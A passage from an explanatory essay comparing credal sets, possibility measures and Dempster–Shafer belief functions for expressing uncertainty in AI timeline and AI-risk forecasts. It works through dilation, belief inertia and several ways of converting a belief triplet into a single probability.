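Sometimes a forecaster's probability range widens whatever they learn, which is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White has used it to argue against credal sets. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* presents White's example with two characters, Jack and Mark. Mark has no evidence about some claim, so his range for it is 0 to 1. Jack, who knows whether the claim is true, paints over a fair coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side.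 He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

Mark now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Suppose one distribution in his set gives the claim a probability of 0.9. Before the toss, it gave a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to heads with the claim facing up, and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to tails with the claim facing up. After the toss, it gives heads a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. In general, each distribution now gives heads the same probability that it gave the claim. Mark's distributions gave the claim every probability from 0 to 1, so his probability for heads, which was exactly 0.5 before the toss, now ranges from 0 to 1.

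If the negation had landed facing up, the same distribution would have given heads 0.1, and the range would again have been 0 to 1. Mark knows all this before the toss. White appeals to the reflection principle, which requires people to adopt now any probability they know they will rationally hold later. By this principle, Mark's range for heads should be 0 to 1 even before the toss, which is absurd for a coin he knows to be fair.

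The philosopher James Joyce accepts that the range widens but denies that Mark would hold the same opinion in both cases. The distributions that give heads a high probability when the claim faces up give heads a low probability when the negation faces up, so the two sets are different even though the range for heads is the same.

Topey doesn't think this difference matters, and gives an example with exact probabilities. Mark can't remember who came to his party and is 0.3 sure that Amanda did. Tomorrow he will learn either that Amanda and Becky both came or both stayed away, or that Amanda and Carl both came or both stayed away. Either way, he will be 0.5 sure that Amanda came. His other beliefs will depend on which news he gets, but he should clearly move to 0.5 now.

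However, every distribution in the coin case follows the rules of probability, whereas an exact probability of 0.3 that is certain to become 0.5 breaks them. For example, under the distribution that assigns the claim a probability of 0.9, the probability of heads will become either 0.9 or 0.1. These outcomes are equally likely, so they average to 0.5, the current probability of heads. Joyce's answer therefore seems enough to show that Mark is consistent.

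Dilation still has drawbacks. Free information never makes a Bayesian's decisions worse in expectation, but it can for someone whose ranges widen. Dilation also makes the width of a range an unreliable measure of how much evidence lies behind it. Mark's exact 0.5 becomes a range of 0 to 1 although he has lost no evidence. A range can also be wide because two reliable witnesses contradict each other, rather than because there are no witnesses.

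Something similar could happen with AI timelines. A company that delays a model may have found it dangerously capable or disappointingly weak. If a forecaster has no idea which is more likely, either a delay or a release on schedule could widen her probability range for E.

### Complete ignorance that no evidence can change

A more serious problem for forecasting is belief inertia. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about whether present methods can reach the milestone, and gives it a probability range of 0 to 1. She then sees an experimental result that is nine times as likely if they can as if they can't. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 would rise to 0.5 to 0.99, but hers stays at 0 to 1, even after a hundred such results, because some distributions in the set start so close to 0 that they remain close to it. One that starts at 1/892, for example, rises only to 0.01 after the first result, and others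 start lower still.

Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, which he thought was of little use in practical problems. He recommended sets that are nearly as wide but exclude the extremes. For the bent coin, suppose each distribution in the set treats the coin as if the forecaster had already seen two tosses, with anywhere from 0 to 2 heads, fractions included. Before any real tosses, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1. After eight heads in ten tosses, it ranges from 8/12 to 10/12, or 0.67 to 0.83, with the single Bayesian estimate of 0.75 in the middle. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the range has narrowed to almost exactly 0.80.

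So a forecaster can begin with a range of 0 to 1 for the next toss and still learn, but she has to decide how many imaginary tosses to use. With ten instead of two, the range after eight heads in ten would be 0.40 to 0.90, and nothing about the coin determines which number she should use. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of credal sets. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that inertia can spread to all of a person's beliefs if the set has to include everything compatible with the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma in which people seem to escape inertia only by letting something other than the evidence shape their beliefs.

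The 2% to 15% example has a related defect. Each distribution in that set fixes the yearly chance, so it stays the same however many years pass without the milestone. If the milestone hadn't arrived by the end of 2045, the forecaster would still give it a probability of 0.08 to 0.48 of arriving in the next four years. A Bayesian with a single distribution over the yearly chance would have moved towards the lower values. The forecaster could discard distributions that made the observed evidence very unlikely. If she dropped any that gave it less than a tenth of the highest probability given by any distribution in the set, the top of her range would fall from 15% to about 13% by the end of 2045. But this departs from Bayes' theorem, and she has to choose the cutoff.

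### Whether the endpoints are arbitrary

Critics of credal sets ask why a forecaster who can't justify a yearly chance of exactly 7% can justify a range of exactly 2% to 15%, since two exact numbers should be harder to justify than one. The forecaster could use a range for each endpoint, but those ranges would have endpoints too. Carr (2019) argues that credal sets face the same worry about arbitrariness that their defenders raise against exact probabilities. She recommends exact probabilities combined with uncertainty about what one ought to believe.

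Defenders can reply that mistakes about endpoints are usually less harmful. A forecaster who isn't sure that 2% and 15% are right can widen the range to 1% and 20%, which changes her range for E from 0.08–0.48 to 0.04–0.59. She gives up some information but claims nothing she can't support. Raising or lowering a single number doesn't have this effect, because it only replaces one exact claim with another. There is a limit to widening, though, since a range of 0 to 1 is useless and, as with belief inertia, may never shrink.

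If Carr's forecaster puts exact weights on the different probabilities she might adopt, those probabilities average to a single number, and the earlier choice between 0.29 and 0.17 shows how much the weights can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer to where to stop is to use a model only as complicated as the problem requires. One probability is enough for a fair coin, but for AI timelines a range preserves a distinction that a single number loses. Putting further ranges around its endpoints would add a lot of work for little benefit.

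This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't make the endpoints correct. Someone who reads "2% to 15%" can't tell whether 16% conflicts with strong evidence or the forecaster merely stopped at 15%. The forecaster should publish her reasons for each endpoint, as Davidson did for his range of first-trial probabilities. She can also publish a best guess inside the range, as the philosopher Aidan Lyon has proposed, so that readers who need one number don't have to take the midpoint.

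## The case for possibility and necessity measures

Writing down a credal set can take many numbers. The four periods of the running example form 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events, and a forecaster might have a separate lower probability for each. In possibility theory, she gives only one number per period, a degree of possibility that runs from 0 if she has ruled the period out to 1 if she has no evidence against it. At least one period must get a 1.

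### Where the idea came from

In the mid-twentieth century, the economist G. L. S. Shackle studied decisions that people make only once. Derbyshire (2026), who applies Shackle's work to risk analysis, describes them as experiments that destroy the existing set of possibilities and create a new one. Nobody can repeat such a decision to see how often it works out. Shackle therefore asked how surprised a person would be by each outcome, which he called the outcome's potential surprise. Several rival outcomes can all have a potential surprise of 0, whereas their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. In *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Derbyshire (2016) proposes the theory as a basis for a kind of forecasting that describes several futures without giving them probabilities.

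The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced possibility theory in 1978. He had earlier invented fuzzy sets, which things can belong to by degrees, and he used them to represent vague statements. "Mary is young" makes 20 a more possible age for Mary than 45, without specifying her age. "AGI is a few years away" restricts the arrival date in the same way. Zadeh's scale is equivalent to Shackle's, since potential surprise is 1 minus possibility, as Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008) point out in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*.

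Didier Dubois and Henri Prade then developed possibility into a general theory of uncertainty. Their survey, *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, covers a qualitative version of the theory, in which degrees of possibility only rank the outcomes, and a quantitative version, in which the sizes of the degrees also matter. Only the quantitative version gives lower and upper probabilities.

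### The rules

A possibility distribution π gives each outcome a degree from 0 to 1. The possibility Π and the necessity N of an event A are then

Π(A) = the highest π among the outcomes in A,

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A).

The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, whereas probability theory adds the probabilities of events that exclude each other. Kimchaiwong, Houssineau and Johansen (2024) explain why in *Redesigning the ensemble Kalman filter with a dedicated model of epistemic uncertainty*. A possibility of 1 means that there is no evidence against an event. If a forecaster has no evidence against arrival by 2030, she can't have any against arrival by 2045, because arrival by 2030 is also arrival by 2045. A possibility of 1 is therefore a weak claim, but a possibility of 0 is a strong one because it rules the event out. According to *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*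 (2026), an event is ruled out only if every outcome in it is implausible.

The necessity of a claim measures how far the evidence rules out the alternatives. The necessity of "A and B" is the smaller of the two necessities, but no matching rule holds for possibility. Heads and tails on an untested coin each have a possibility of 1, yet "heads and tails" on a single toss has a possibility of 0. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (1988), Dubois and Prade corrected a critic, Peter Cheeseman, who thought the theory gave "A and B" the smaller of the two possibilities.

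### The two experts' distributions

Expert 1 is at least 0.4 sure of E, so the periods outside E can have a possibility of at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Expert 1 is also at least 0.8 sure of "E or M", so L and X can have a possibility of at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each period gets the highest possibility that both statements allow, because a lower value would imply evidence that the expert hasn't offered.

Expert 2 is at least 0.3 sure of L, so the other periods each have a possibility of at most 0.7. The expert is also at least 0.7 sure of "M or L", so E and X each have a possibility of at most 0.3.

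| Period | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| E (by end of 2030) | 1 | 0.3 |
| M (2031–2045) | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| L (2046–2100) | 0.2 | 1 |
| X (after 2100 or never) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The column totals, 2 and 2.3, have no meaning. In Shackle's terms, Expert 1's surprise would be 0 for arrival by 2030, 0.4 for arrival in 2031–2045, and 0.8 for anything later.

The possibility and necessity of arrival by the two dates follow from the table.

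| Arrival | Expert | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 − max(0.6, 0.2, 0.2) = 0.4 |
| By end of 2030 | 2 | 0.3 | 1 − max(0.7, 1, 0.3) = 0 |
| By end of 2045 | 1 | max(1, 0.6) = 1 | 1 − max(0.2, 0.2) = 0.8 |
| By end of 2045 | 2 | max(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7 | 1 − max(1, 0.3) = 0 |

These are the same ranges that the experts' credal sets gave.

### When a possibility is an upper probability

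The ranges agree because each expert's statements are about nested sets of periods, where each set lies inside the next. Expert 1 made one statement about E and another about "E or M", which contains E. Dubois and Prade studied the general condition in *When Upper Probabilities Are Possibility Measures* (1992). In *Bayesian Conditioning in Possibility Theory* (1997), they describe a possibility distribution as a faithful encoding of lower bounds on the probabilities of nested sets.

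The event "M or X" shows why the maximum is correct here. Expert 1's upper probabilities are 0.6 for M and 0.2 for X. At least 0.4 of the probability has to go to E, so "M or X" can have at most 0.6, which it reaches if all the rest goes to M. This equals the maximum of the two upper probabilities, while their sum, 0.8, is too high.

The same argument works for any event and any nested statements. If the expert is at least 0.8 sure of the largest nested set that doesn't overlap with the event, the event has a probability of at most 0.2, and some distribution in the credal set gives it exactly 0.2. *Supremum preserving upper probabilities* extends this to more general collections of nested sets, under some continuity conditions.

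Possibility measures fail when the statements aren't nested. Suppose another forecaster thinks that present methods will either reach the milestone soon or turn out to be a dead end, and is at least 0.4 sure of E and at least 0.3 sure of L. The upper probabilities are 0.7 for E, 0.6 for L and 0.3 each for M and X. None is 1, so they can't form a possibility distribution. The maximum rule would also give "E or L" a value of 0.7, although its upper probability is 1.

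This forecaster could publish a possibility distribution that assigns 1 to E and L and 0.3 to M and X. Readers could still tell that she is at least 0.7 sure of "E or L", but not how that support is divided between them. Her range for E would widen from 0.4–0.7 to 0–1.

### Converting ordinary forecasts

Most published forecasts are probabilities, often given as 10%, 50% and 90% dates. In March 2026, for example, Ord gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2029, a 50% chance by 2038 and a 90% chance by 2126. Destercke and colleagues find it natural to treat nested intervals with different confidence levels as a possibility distribution. Ord is 80% confident in the interval from 2029 to 2126, so dates inside it get a possibility of 1 and dates outside it get 0.2.

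This conversion loses the median completely. Some dates on both sides of 2038 have a possibility of 1, so the probability of arrival by 2038 can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Adding a 50% or 20% interval wouldn't help, because it would also extend to both sides of the median.

The forecaster can instead use sets of the form "by this date" or "after this date", which are nested too.

| Arrival | From the 80% interval | From "by" statements | From "after" statements |
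|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2029–2038 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2038–2126 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After 2126 or never | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The "by" column keeps only the lower bounds on the probability of arrival, which are 10% before 2029, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2126. Arrival before 2029 therefore gets a range of 0.1 to 1. The "after" column keeps only the upper bounds, which are the same percentages for the same dates. Only a distribution with exactly Ord's three quantiles fits both columns, so a forecaster who publishes both preserves all three quantiles.

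Destercke and colleagues prove that a pair of possibility distributions can represent any p-box in this way. The forecaster who gave the milestone a yearly chance between 2% and 15% needs such a pair, because her range for E was 0.08 to 0.48. However, a pair is harder to read. For M, her "by" statements give a possibility of 0.92 and her "after" statements give 0.95, but no distribution that satisfies all the bounds gives M more than 0.88. Taking the smaller of two possibilities is also one way to combine different experts' distributions. Because that value can be too high, *A geometric and game-theoretic study of the conjunction of possibility measures* (2014) defines the combined upper probability by the distributions that both credal sets contain.

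A forecaster may also give an exact probability for every period, for example 0.2 for E, 0.4 for M, 0.3 for L and 0.1 for X. *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 2001) recommends different conversions depending on where the probabilities came from.

If the probabilities came from plenty of data, the conversion should preserve as much information as it can. The possibility of a period is then the total probability of all the periods that are no more probable than it. For L, this is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (Martin, Singer and Williams, 2025) calls this the probability-to-possibility transform.

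If the probabilities are someone's opinion, they may not show how little that person knows, as with the 50% for the bent coin. Dubois and colleagues assume that a person who has to bet divides any undecided weight equally among the outcomes it could belong to. Many states of evidence would then lead to the same bets, and they choose the least informative one. To get a period's possibility, they compare its probability with that of each of the four periods, including itself, and add up the smaller value from each comparison. For E, this is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.

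| Period | Probability | Possibility if from data | Possibility if from opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| M | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A probability of exactly 0.2 for arrival by 2030 becomes a range of 0 to 0.3 in one case and 0 to 0.7 in the other. Readers who know which conversion the forecaster used can reverse it and recover the original probabilities. But if they use the possibilities only as bounds, they have less information than the original probabilities gave.

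AI timeline forecasts are mostly opinions, so the more cautious conversion seems the better fit. But it can't show how much a particular forecaster knows, because it would give the same range to someone who had studied the question for years and someone who had guessed if both named the same probabilities. It is better to ask forecasters directly for nested statements like those of Experts 1 and 2.

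### Complete ignorance

A forecaster who knows nothing gives every period a possibility of 1. As a result, every event that could happen has a possibility of 1, and every event that could fail to happen has a necessity of 0. Martin and colleagues note that the credal set then contains every probability distribution, including narrow ones, and that no single distribution, however wide, can represent this ignorance.

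The range for E is 0 to 1 however the forecaster divides up the years. If she merges M, L and X into "not by 2030", the merged outcome gets the highest of their possibilities, which is 1. If she splits the future into single years, each year gets a possibility of 1. Equal probabilities, by contrast, gave E 0.25, 0.5 or about 0.05, depending on the division.

Dubois and Prade use a horse race to illustrate the problem with expressing ignorance as probabilities. Suppose someone is equally ignorant about whether horse 4 will win and whether any even-numbered horse will win. If she gives both the same probability, she implies that no other even-numbered horse can win. Likewise, a forecaster who knows nothing about whether AI will arrive by 2030 or by 2045, and so gives each a probability of 0.5, implies that the probability of arrival after 2030 but by 2045 is zero.

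Bayesians answer that she should first list the horses and then assign the probabilities. Dubois and Prade accept this for dice but think experts often can't make such a list, or have to change it later. A timeline forecaster might split X into "after 2100", "technically impossible" and "permanently banned". With equal probabilities, this would lower the probability of E from 1/4 to 1/6, but with possibilities, the range for E would stay the same.

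### Updating on new evidence

Possibility theorists have studied several ways to update. In the numerical version that Thomas and Houssineau (2024), in *Improving Active Learning with a Bayesian Representation of Epistemic Uncertainty*, use, the forecaster multiplies each outcome's possibility by its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that outcome is true. She then divides by the largest product, so that the highest possibility is 1 again:

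new π(outcome) = π(outcome) × likelihood(outcome) / largest such product.

Bayes' theorem has the same form, except that it divides by the sum of the products.

Suppose AI progress slows sharply in 2028. Expert 1 thinks the slowdown had a probability of 0.2 if the milestone arrives by 2030, 0.5 if it arrives in 2031–2045, and 0.8 if it arrives later or never.

| Period | Old possibility | Likelihood | Product | New possibility |
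|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 |
| L | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| X | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

M is now the only fully possible period. Expert 1's range for arrival by 2030 falls from 0.4–1 to 0–0.67, and the range for arrival by 2045 widens from 0.8–1 to 0.47–1.

Updating every distribution in Expert 1's credal set with Bayes' theorem gives a different answer. The distribution with all its probability on E still gives E a probability of 1, so the upper probability of E remains 1. The lower probability comes from the distribution with 0.4 on E, 0.4 on M and 0.2 on later periods, which now gives E a probability of 0.08 / 0.44 = 0.18. The range is therefore 0.18 to 1, compared with 0 to 0.67 under the possibility rule, and neither range contains the other. Expert 1's possibilities were exact upper probabilities for the credal set before the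 update, but the updated possibilities aren't even valid upper bounds for the updated set.

The disagreement is largest when the forecaster starts from complete ignorance. In the example of belief inertia, she knew nothing about whether present methods could reach the milestone, and then saw a result nine times as likely if they could as if they couldn't. Her credal set gave "they can" a range of 0 to 1 both before and after the result. Under the possibility rule, "they can" keeps a possibility of 1 and "they can't" falls to 1/9, so the range for "they can" becomes 0.89 to 1. A second result of the same strength would raise the lower value to 0.99. She can therefore start from complete ignorance and still learn, without first choosing a number of imaginary observations.

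But this lower value is hard to interpret as a probability. A Bayesian who began with a probability of 0.01 for "they can" would now assign it only 0.08, and the forecaster said at the start that she couldn't rule out this Bayesian's opinion. The evidence has established that "they can" explains the result nine times as well as "they can't". That is useful, but someone betting on the answer also needs some idea of how plausible each was beforehand.

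Something similar happens if 2030 ends without the milestone. E drops to 0, and Expert 1's other possibilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become 1, 0.33 and 0.33. The range for M is now 0.67 to 1, whereas updating the whole credal set gave 0 to 1. In this case, the possibility rule has the same effect as keeping only the distributions that gave "not by 2030" its highest probability, 0.6, and applying Bayes' theorem to those. They all put 0.4 on E and at least 0.4 on M, so the updated probability of M is at least 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67.

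The result is much more informative and seems a sensible default, since Expert 1 leaned strongly towards arrival by 2045. However, the possibility rule gets it by discarding every distribution that gave E a probability above 0.4, including some that Expert 1 might have favoured. A conditional statement made in advance is still safer.

The rule has worked well on some problems with a lot of data. Kimchaiwong and colleagues used it in a possibilistic version of the ensemble Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing system through noisy observations. Their version performed well with small samples and could outperform the standard filters at the same sample size. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, start from complete ignorance about a neural network's parameters and obtain uncertainty estimates that are competitive with or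 better than those from other methods. These results are reasons to take the rule seriously, but both applications had many observations to learn from and known answers to check against, which AI timeline forecasters lack for the distant milestones.

### Why yes/no questions get a one-sided bound

The main weakness of possibility measures is that the range for any event A, from its necessity N(A) to its possibility Π(A), must start at 0 or end at 1. This is because at least one outcome must have a possibility of 1. If that outcome belongs to A, then Π(A) = 1. If it belongs to "not A", then Π(not A) = 1, so N(A) = 1 − Π(not A) = 0.

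A possibility measure cannot produce a range such as 0.3 to 0.6, because it cannot give positive lower values to both an event and its negation. A forecaster might have moderate evidence that the milestone will arrive by 2045, perhaps from the recent speed of progress, and moderate evidence that it won't, perhaps from doubts about how far present methods will scale. If she is at least 0.3 sure that it will and at least 0.4 sure that it won't, her range is 0.3 to 0.6. With a possibility measure, she can publish 0.3 to 1 and leave out her evidence against, or publish 0 to 0.6 and leave out her evidence in favour.

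The two coins from the beginning illustrate this loss. A forecaster who knows a coin is fair assigns heads a probability of exactly 0.5. The only possibility distribution that covers this probability without favouring one side gives 1 to both heads and tails, which is also the distribution for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. People turned to lower and upper values partly to tell these coins apart, but possibility theory can't do this for a single toss.

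In *The Probability of a Possibility*, Boutilier (1993) makes a related objection. If a person believes neither a claim nor its negation, both have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, even if the evidence makes one of them more probable. He concludes that possibility and probability measure different things. In his system, possibility shows which outcomes a person takes seriously and how readily she would turn to the others if those were ruled out, and probabilities distinguish between outcomes with the same possibility. This answers the objection, but it brings back the exact probabilities that a forecaster under deep uncertainty was trying to avoid.

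Defenders can reply that one-sidedness is natural if the numbers measure surprise. Something has to happen, so a person who would be surprised by every outcome has not thought her expectations through. On this reading, a positive necessity means that she believes the claim at least weakly, and she shouldn't also believe its negation. This is a good defence of the theory as an account of what people accept, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to report evidence on both sides, because she may not have accepted either answer.

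Destercke and colleagues also defend possibility distributions as the simplest representation of incomplete knowledge, though they admit that these will sometimes be insufficient. An expert assessing four periods has to choose at most three numbers, since one of the four is always 1. With 75 outcomes, one for each year from 2027 to 2100 and one for "later or never", she would need at most 74 numbers, while a general set of lower probabilities could need more than 10²². Destercke and colleagues also cite a psychological study in which people sometimes handled uncertainty according to the rules of possibility theory.

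Dubois and colleagues add that it is far too optimistic to assume a single probability distribution faithfully represents what a person believes, because people usually have incomplete knowledge. They consider a possibility distribution more faithful because it is more cautious. Martin and colleagues also argue from calibration, based on the false confidence theorem.

Caution is useful when an expert's evidence mostly points one way, as it does for Experts 1 and 2, whose distributions reproduce everything they said. But if an expert has evidence against arrival by 2045 and also good reasons to expect it, a range of 0 to 0.6 misleads readers, who will assume that she has no reasons to expect it. Dividing the future into more periods doesn't remove the problem, since each event still gets a one-sided range. A pair of distributions allows two-sided ranges, but the forecaster then has to choose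 twice as many numbers and can no longer find the upper value of every event by taking a maximum.

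## The case for belief functions

A forecaster may have some evidence that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2045 and some evidence that it won't. With a belief function, she can report both. She can divide a total weight of 1, putting part on "by the end of 2045" and part on "after 2045 or never", and leaving the rest uncommitted.

The statistician Arthur Dempster published the mathematics of belief functions in 1967. Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), which is usually called Dempster–Shafer theory.

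### Weights on sets of outcomes

A mass function m gives each set of outcomes a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to 1. In Shafer's version, the empty set gets 0. Mass on a set with several outcomes represents evidence that the true outcome is in the set, without indicating which one it is. Mass on the frame, the set of all possible outcomes, represents ignorance.

The belief and plausibility of an event A are then

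Bel(A) = the total mass on sets that lie entirely within A,

Pl(A) = the total mass on sets that have at least one outcome in common with A.

A set that has no outcome in common with A lies within "not A", so Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

Expert 1 is at least 0.4 sure of E, so E gets a mass of 0.4. Expert 1 is also at least 0.8 sure of "E or M". The 0.4 on E already counts towards this, so the pair {E, M} gets only the other 0.4. The remaining 0.2 goes to the whole frame. Expert 2's masses follow in the same way.

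| Set of periods | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {E} | 0.4 | 0 |
| {L} | 0 | 0.3 |
| {E, M} | 0.4 | 0 |
| {M, L} | 0 | 0.4 |
| {E, M, L, X} | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Expert 1's belief in M is 0, because neither expert puts any mass on M alone, and the plausibility is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Expert 1's belief in arrival by the end of 2045 is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the plausibility is 1. Every range is the same as with the experts' credal sets and possibility distributions.

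The match with possibility theory depends on nesting. Each of Expert 1's sets lies inside the next, so an outcome that an event shares with one set also belongs to all the larger ones. A single outcome therefore accounts for the event's whole plausibility, which is why taking the maximum works. If a forecaster instead puts all her mass on single outcomes, each outcome is either inside an event or outside it, so belief and plausibility are equal and she has an ordinary probability distribution.

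Belief functions also cover cases between these two. The forecaster whose range of 0.3 to 0.6 for arrival by 2045 didn't fit a possibility measure can put 0.3 on {E, M}, 0.4 on {L, X} and 0.3 on the whole frame. She can also represent the two coins differently, with 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails for the well-tested coin and 1 on {heads, tails} for the bent one.

Belief functions require more choices, since any set of outcomes could receive mass. In practice this matters less than it seems, because an expert only has to name the sets her evidence supports. Expert 1 named two, and the remaining mass went to the whole frame.

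### A proposal for AI risk

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends belief functions to policymakers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The brief is about whether that will happen, not when AI will reach a milestone. Lohn had not seen anyone apply the theory to AI risk before, and nobody seems to have done so since.

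He starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Someone who asks about a star could mean three different things:

- How sure can you be of a star? You know of one starred side in six, so your belief is 1/6.
- How plausible is a star? Only two sides are known to be blank, so the plausibility is 4/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate 1/3.

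Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet of certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is (1/6, 2/6, 3/6). It is a mass function for a question with two answers, so the event's belief is C and its plausibility is C + I.

He thinks policymakers should keep asking experts for probabilities but add two questions: how certain are you that this will happen, and how certain are you that it won't? It would be better to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. The same questions would work for a date, such as arrival by the end of 2045.

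Belief functions would be easy to add to existing surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Neither number shows how much of the remaining 38% or 30% is evidence against such an event and how much is ignorance.

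An analyst can't reliably recover this information afterwards. Lohn notes that if an expert gives 20%, the analyst could write (0.2, 0, 0.8), assuming the expert is ignorant about the rest, or (0.2, 0.8, 0), assuming the expert is sure about it. The plausibility is 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Lohn gives the example of a study in which two groups disagreed about the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The "skeptics" put it at 0.001 and the "concerned" group at 0.25, which is 250 times as high. Yet both groups could have the same belief, 0.0005, that extinction will happen. The skeptics' triplet might be (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group's (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998), in which case they would disagree only about the evidence against extinction and about how much they don't know.

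Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but the study's findings suggest otherwise. The concerned group found it significant that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. That suggests a high C for one group and a high N for the other. But the concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with many steps, so the groups may well have treated ignorance differently too, though nobody had asked them the questions that would settle it.

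Policymakers might misread plausibility under the proposal. Lohn expects the high level of ignorance about AI to produce alarmingly large plausibilities, which might motivate stronger policy. But a danger that nobody has studied would also have a plausibility of about 1, so a large plausibility is informative only when read alongside the belief.

### From a triplet to one probability

Lohn calculates a probability from a triplet with the formula p = C/(C + N). For the die, this gives (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3. It also gives 0.25 for the triplet (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), one of his possible readings of the concerned group's forecast.

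This formula ignores I. It assumes that whatever the expert doesn't know would divide between "yes" and "no" in the same ratio as what the expert does know. That makes sense for the die if the three hidden sides are probably like the three visible ones, but much less sense when 0.4% of the weight determines how the other 99.6% divides. Swapping the two small numbers would raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.75, although the expert would still know almost nothing.

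A common alternative is the pignistic probability. It divides each mass equally among the outcomes in its set, as Dubois, Prade and Smets assumed a person does when forced to bet. For (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), it is 0.001 + 0.996/2 = 0.499. The calculation assumes indifference, giving each answer half of the undecided 0.996 because nothing in the evidence favours either one.

A third method divides the plausibility of each answer by the sum of the plausibilities. The plausibility is 0.997 for extinction and 0.999 for no extinction, so the normalised plausibility of extinction is 0.997/(0.997 + 0.999) = 0.4995. In Bayesian terms, the method starts from even odds and treats the two plausibilities as likelihoods, meaning the probability of the evidence under each answer. Because the likelihoods are almost equal, the probability of extinction stays close to 0.5.

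Lohn says that, from a Bayesian perspective, his formula treats ignorance as a uniform prior of 0.5. This is correct if C and N are likelihoods, because evidence three times as probable without extinction lowers the probability of extinction from 0.5 to 0.25. But Lohn defines C and N as degrees of certainty. An expert who is 0.003 certain that there will be no extinction hasn't claimed that the evidence is three times as probable without extinction.

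| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Pignistic | Normalised plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die (1/6, 2/6, 3/6) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.4995 |
| Skeptics (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Concerned (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) | 0.25 | 0.4995 | 0.4997 |

With the pignistic conversion, the probabilities from the two groups' triplets differ by a factor of two instead of 250. Lohn's general point still holds, because two other triplets with a shared belief of 0.0005, (0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001) and (0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499), have pignistic probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. In these triplets, however, the skeptics are almost certain that there will be no extinction, whereas in Lohn's version they were half ignorant. Anyone who works backwards from a published probability to a triplet has to know which conversion the expert had in mind, and the expert probably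 wasn't thinking of one. This is a good reason to ask experts for the triplet directly.

Lohn's formula shouldn't be used for timelines, because it fails badly on one-sided evidence and can give inconsistent results when there are more than two outcomes. Expert 1 has a belief of 0.4 in E and 0 in "not E", so the formula gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0) = 1, which turns a belief of 0.4 in arrival by 2030 into certainty. The forecaster who put 0.3 on {E, M} and 0.4 on {L, X} gets 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for arrival by 2045, but 0 for each of the four periods separately.

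Pignistic probabilities don't have these defects. Expert 1's are

E: 0.4 + 0.4/2 + 0.2/4 = 0.65,

M: 0.4/2 + 0.2/4 = 0.25,

and 0.05 each for L and X. Expert 2's are 0.075 for E, 0.275 for M, 0.575 for L and 0.075 for X. Both sets of numbers sum to 1. However, partition dependence returns, because equal shares depend on how many outcomes there are. The next table shows Expert 1's probability of arrival by 2030 under three divisions of the future.

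| Division | Pignistic | Normalised plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| E and "not E" | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| The four periods | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Single years from 2027 to 2100, then "later or never" | 0.49 | 0.17 |

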